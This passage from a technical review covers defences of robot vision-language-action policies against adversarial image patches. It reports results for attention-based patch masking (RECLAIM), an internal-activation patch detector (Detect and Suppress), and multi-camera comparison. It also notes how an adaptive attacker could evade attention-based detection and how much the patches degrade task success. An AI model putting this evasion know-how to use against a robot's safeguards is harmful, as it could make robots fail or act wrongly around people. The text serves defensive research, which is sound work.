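Simple image cleaning does little against patches. With patches computed from 30 frames, Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered OpenVLA's failure rate from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring lowered it to 80.2%. The attacker had not adapted the patches to either method. A patch makes large, bold changes to the image, so a filter that removes faint detail leaves most of the patch in place.

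Another approach is to find the patch and cover it. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use the policy's own attention to do this, without retraining it. Their defence has three parts:

1. It looks for places that hold the policy's attention steadily over time, and gives less weight to those where the robot's arm and gripper should be.
2. It tries different edits to each suspicious region, such as replacing it with grey, and checks how the policy responds. A good edit draws attention away from the region and makes the policy more certain of its next action. A different kind of edit must also leave attention similarly distributed over the rest of the image.
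3. It remembers edits that worked and checks them again as the arm moves, since a useful object may enter the covered region. If no edit passes the checks, the policy receives the original image.

The measure of steadiness is the running mean of attention at a location divided by its standard deviation:

$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is now just a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two places both have a mean of 0.04, but the standard deviation is 0.005 at one and 0.02 at the other, their scores are about 8 and 2. A patch that always attracts attention in the same place is therefore easier to find than one whose effect moves around. A stationary object that the robot needs can also score highly, which is why the defence tests its edits before using them.

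Against one standard patch attack, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 53%. PAD, an earlier method that also locates and removes patches, raised it to 41%. Across four attacks, success with RECLAIM ranged from 38% to 55%. OpenVLA completes about 76% of LIBERO tasks when there is no patch, so even the best of these results is about 21 percentage points lower. RECLAIM took 0.55 seconds per control step, or fewer than two decisions a second, and the accelerated version of PAD took more than four times as long. RECLAIM also relies on accurate joint readings and camera calibration that an attacker cannot falsify.

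All four attacks predate RECLAIM, so these figures do not measure its resistance to an adaptive attacker, who could look for a patch that misleads the policy without holding its attention. Lu and colleagues' attack, one of the four, deliberately attracts attention. Removing that goal raised the victim's success rate in one test only from 61.5% to 62.5%, so the goal contributed little to the damage. The patch may still have attracted attention as a side effect.

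### Detecting a patch inside the network

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, look for traces of a patch in the policy's internal activity. They average the activity in one layer over the parts of the input to get a vector $\bar{h}_t$, then pass it to a simple classifier:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \bar{h}_t + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability. Training on examples with and without a patch sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the defence weakens one internal feature that tends to be active when the patch is present.

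The tests used one universal patch for each policy, which appeared 3 or 10 times during each attempt. On the VLA π0.5, the detector caught 82% to 85% of attacked steps and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 0.7% of clean ones. A task of 520 clean steps would therefore produce two to four false alarms if the detector ran at every step. False alarms did little harm, since π0.5's success rate without an attack stayed at about 54%.

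The benefit was small, however. With 10 appearances of the patch, the defence raised π0.5's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%. With 3 appearances, the rate rose from 46.8% to 49.2%, a gain that could easily be due to chance in tests of 500 attempts. For SmolVLA, a second policy, the gains were at most 1.4 percentage points, and success without an attack fell from 41% to 37%. Better detection would not solve the problem, because even when Horiba and colleagues gave the defence the exact times the patch was present, π0.5 succeeded only 52.2% of the time with 3 appearances and 29.2% with 10.

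A printed patch that stayed in view would be a harder test. The detector would trigger on most steps, so the feature would be weakened almost continuously. When the experimenters weakened it at every step with no patch present, π0.5's success rate fell from 54% to 35%. They leave testing on attacks new to the detector for future work.

### Comparing cameras and actions

If a robot has several cameras, a defender could compare the actions its policy chooses with different cameras covered, which is not possible with a single game screen. If covering one camera changes the action sharply, its view may contain something harmful, although it may also be the only camera with a clear view of the object. Looking for geometric disagreement between the cameras would not help, because their views of a physical patch should be consistent.

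Yang and colleagues' simulations suggest when comparing cameras might work as a defence. The patterned ball lowered success by 31 to 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see it, and by 14 to 19 points when only one could. With only one view affected, the robot could perhaps rely on the other two, as agents that switch between sensors do. The ball did more harm when only the wrist cameras saw it than when only the overhead camera did. Ignoring the wrist cameras would remove the more damaging view, but Yang and colleagues think those cameras matter more because they provide the most important information for the task. No published study appears to have tested this defence against universal patches.

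Detectors based on actions do not depend on how the patch looks, but the patch could also mislead a detector that predicts the arm's next movement from the policy's own camera images. The robot's joint readings could provide separate evidence, since a printed patch does not alter them. They show how the arm moved, but judging whether the movement suited the task also requires the locations of the objects.
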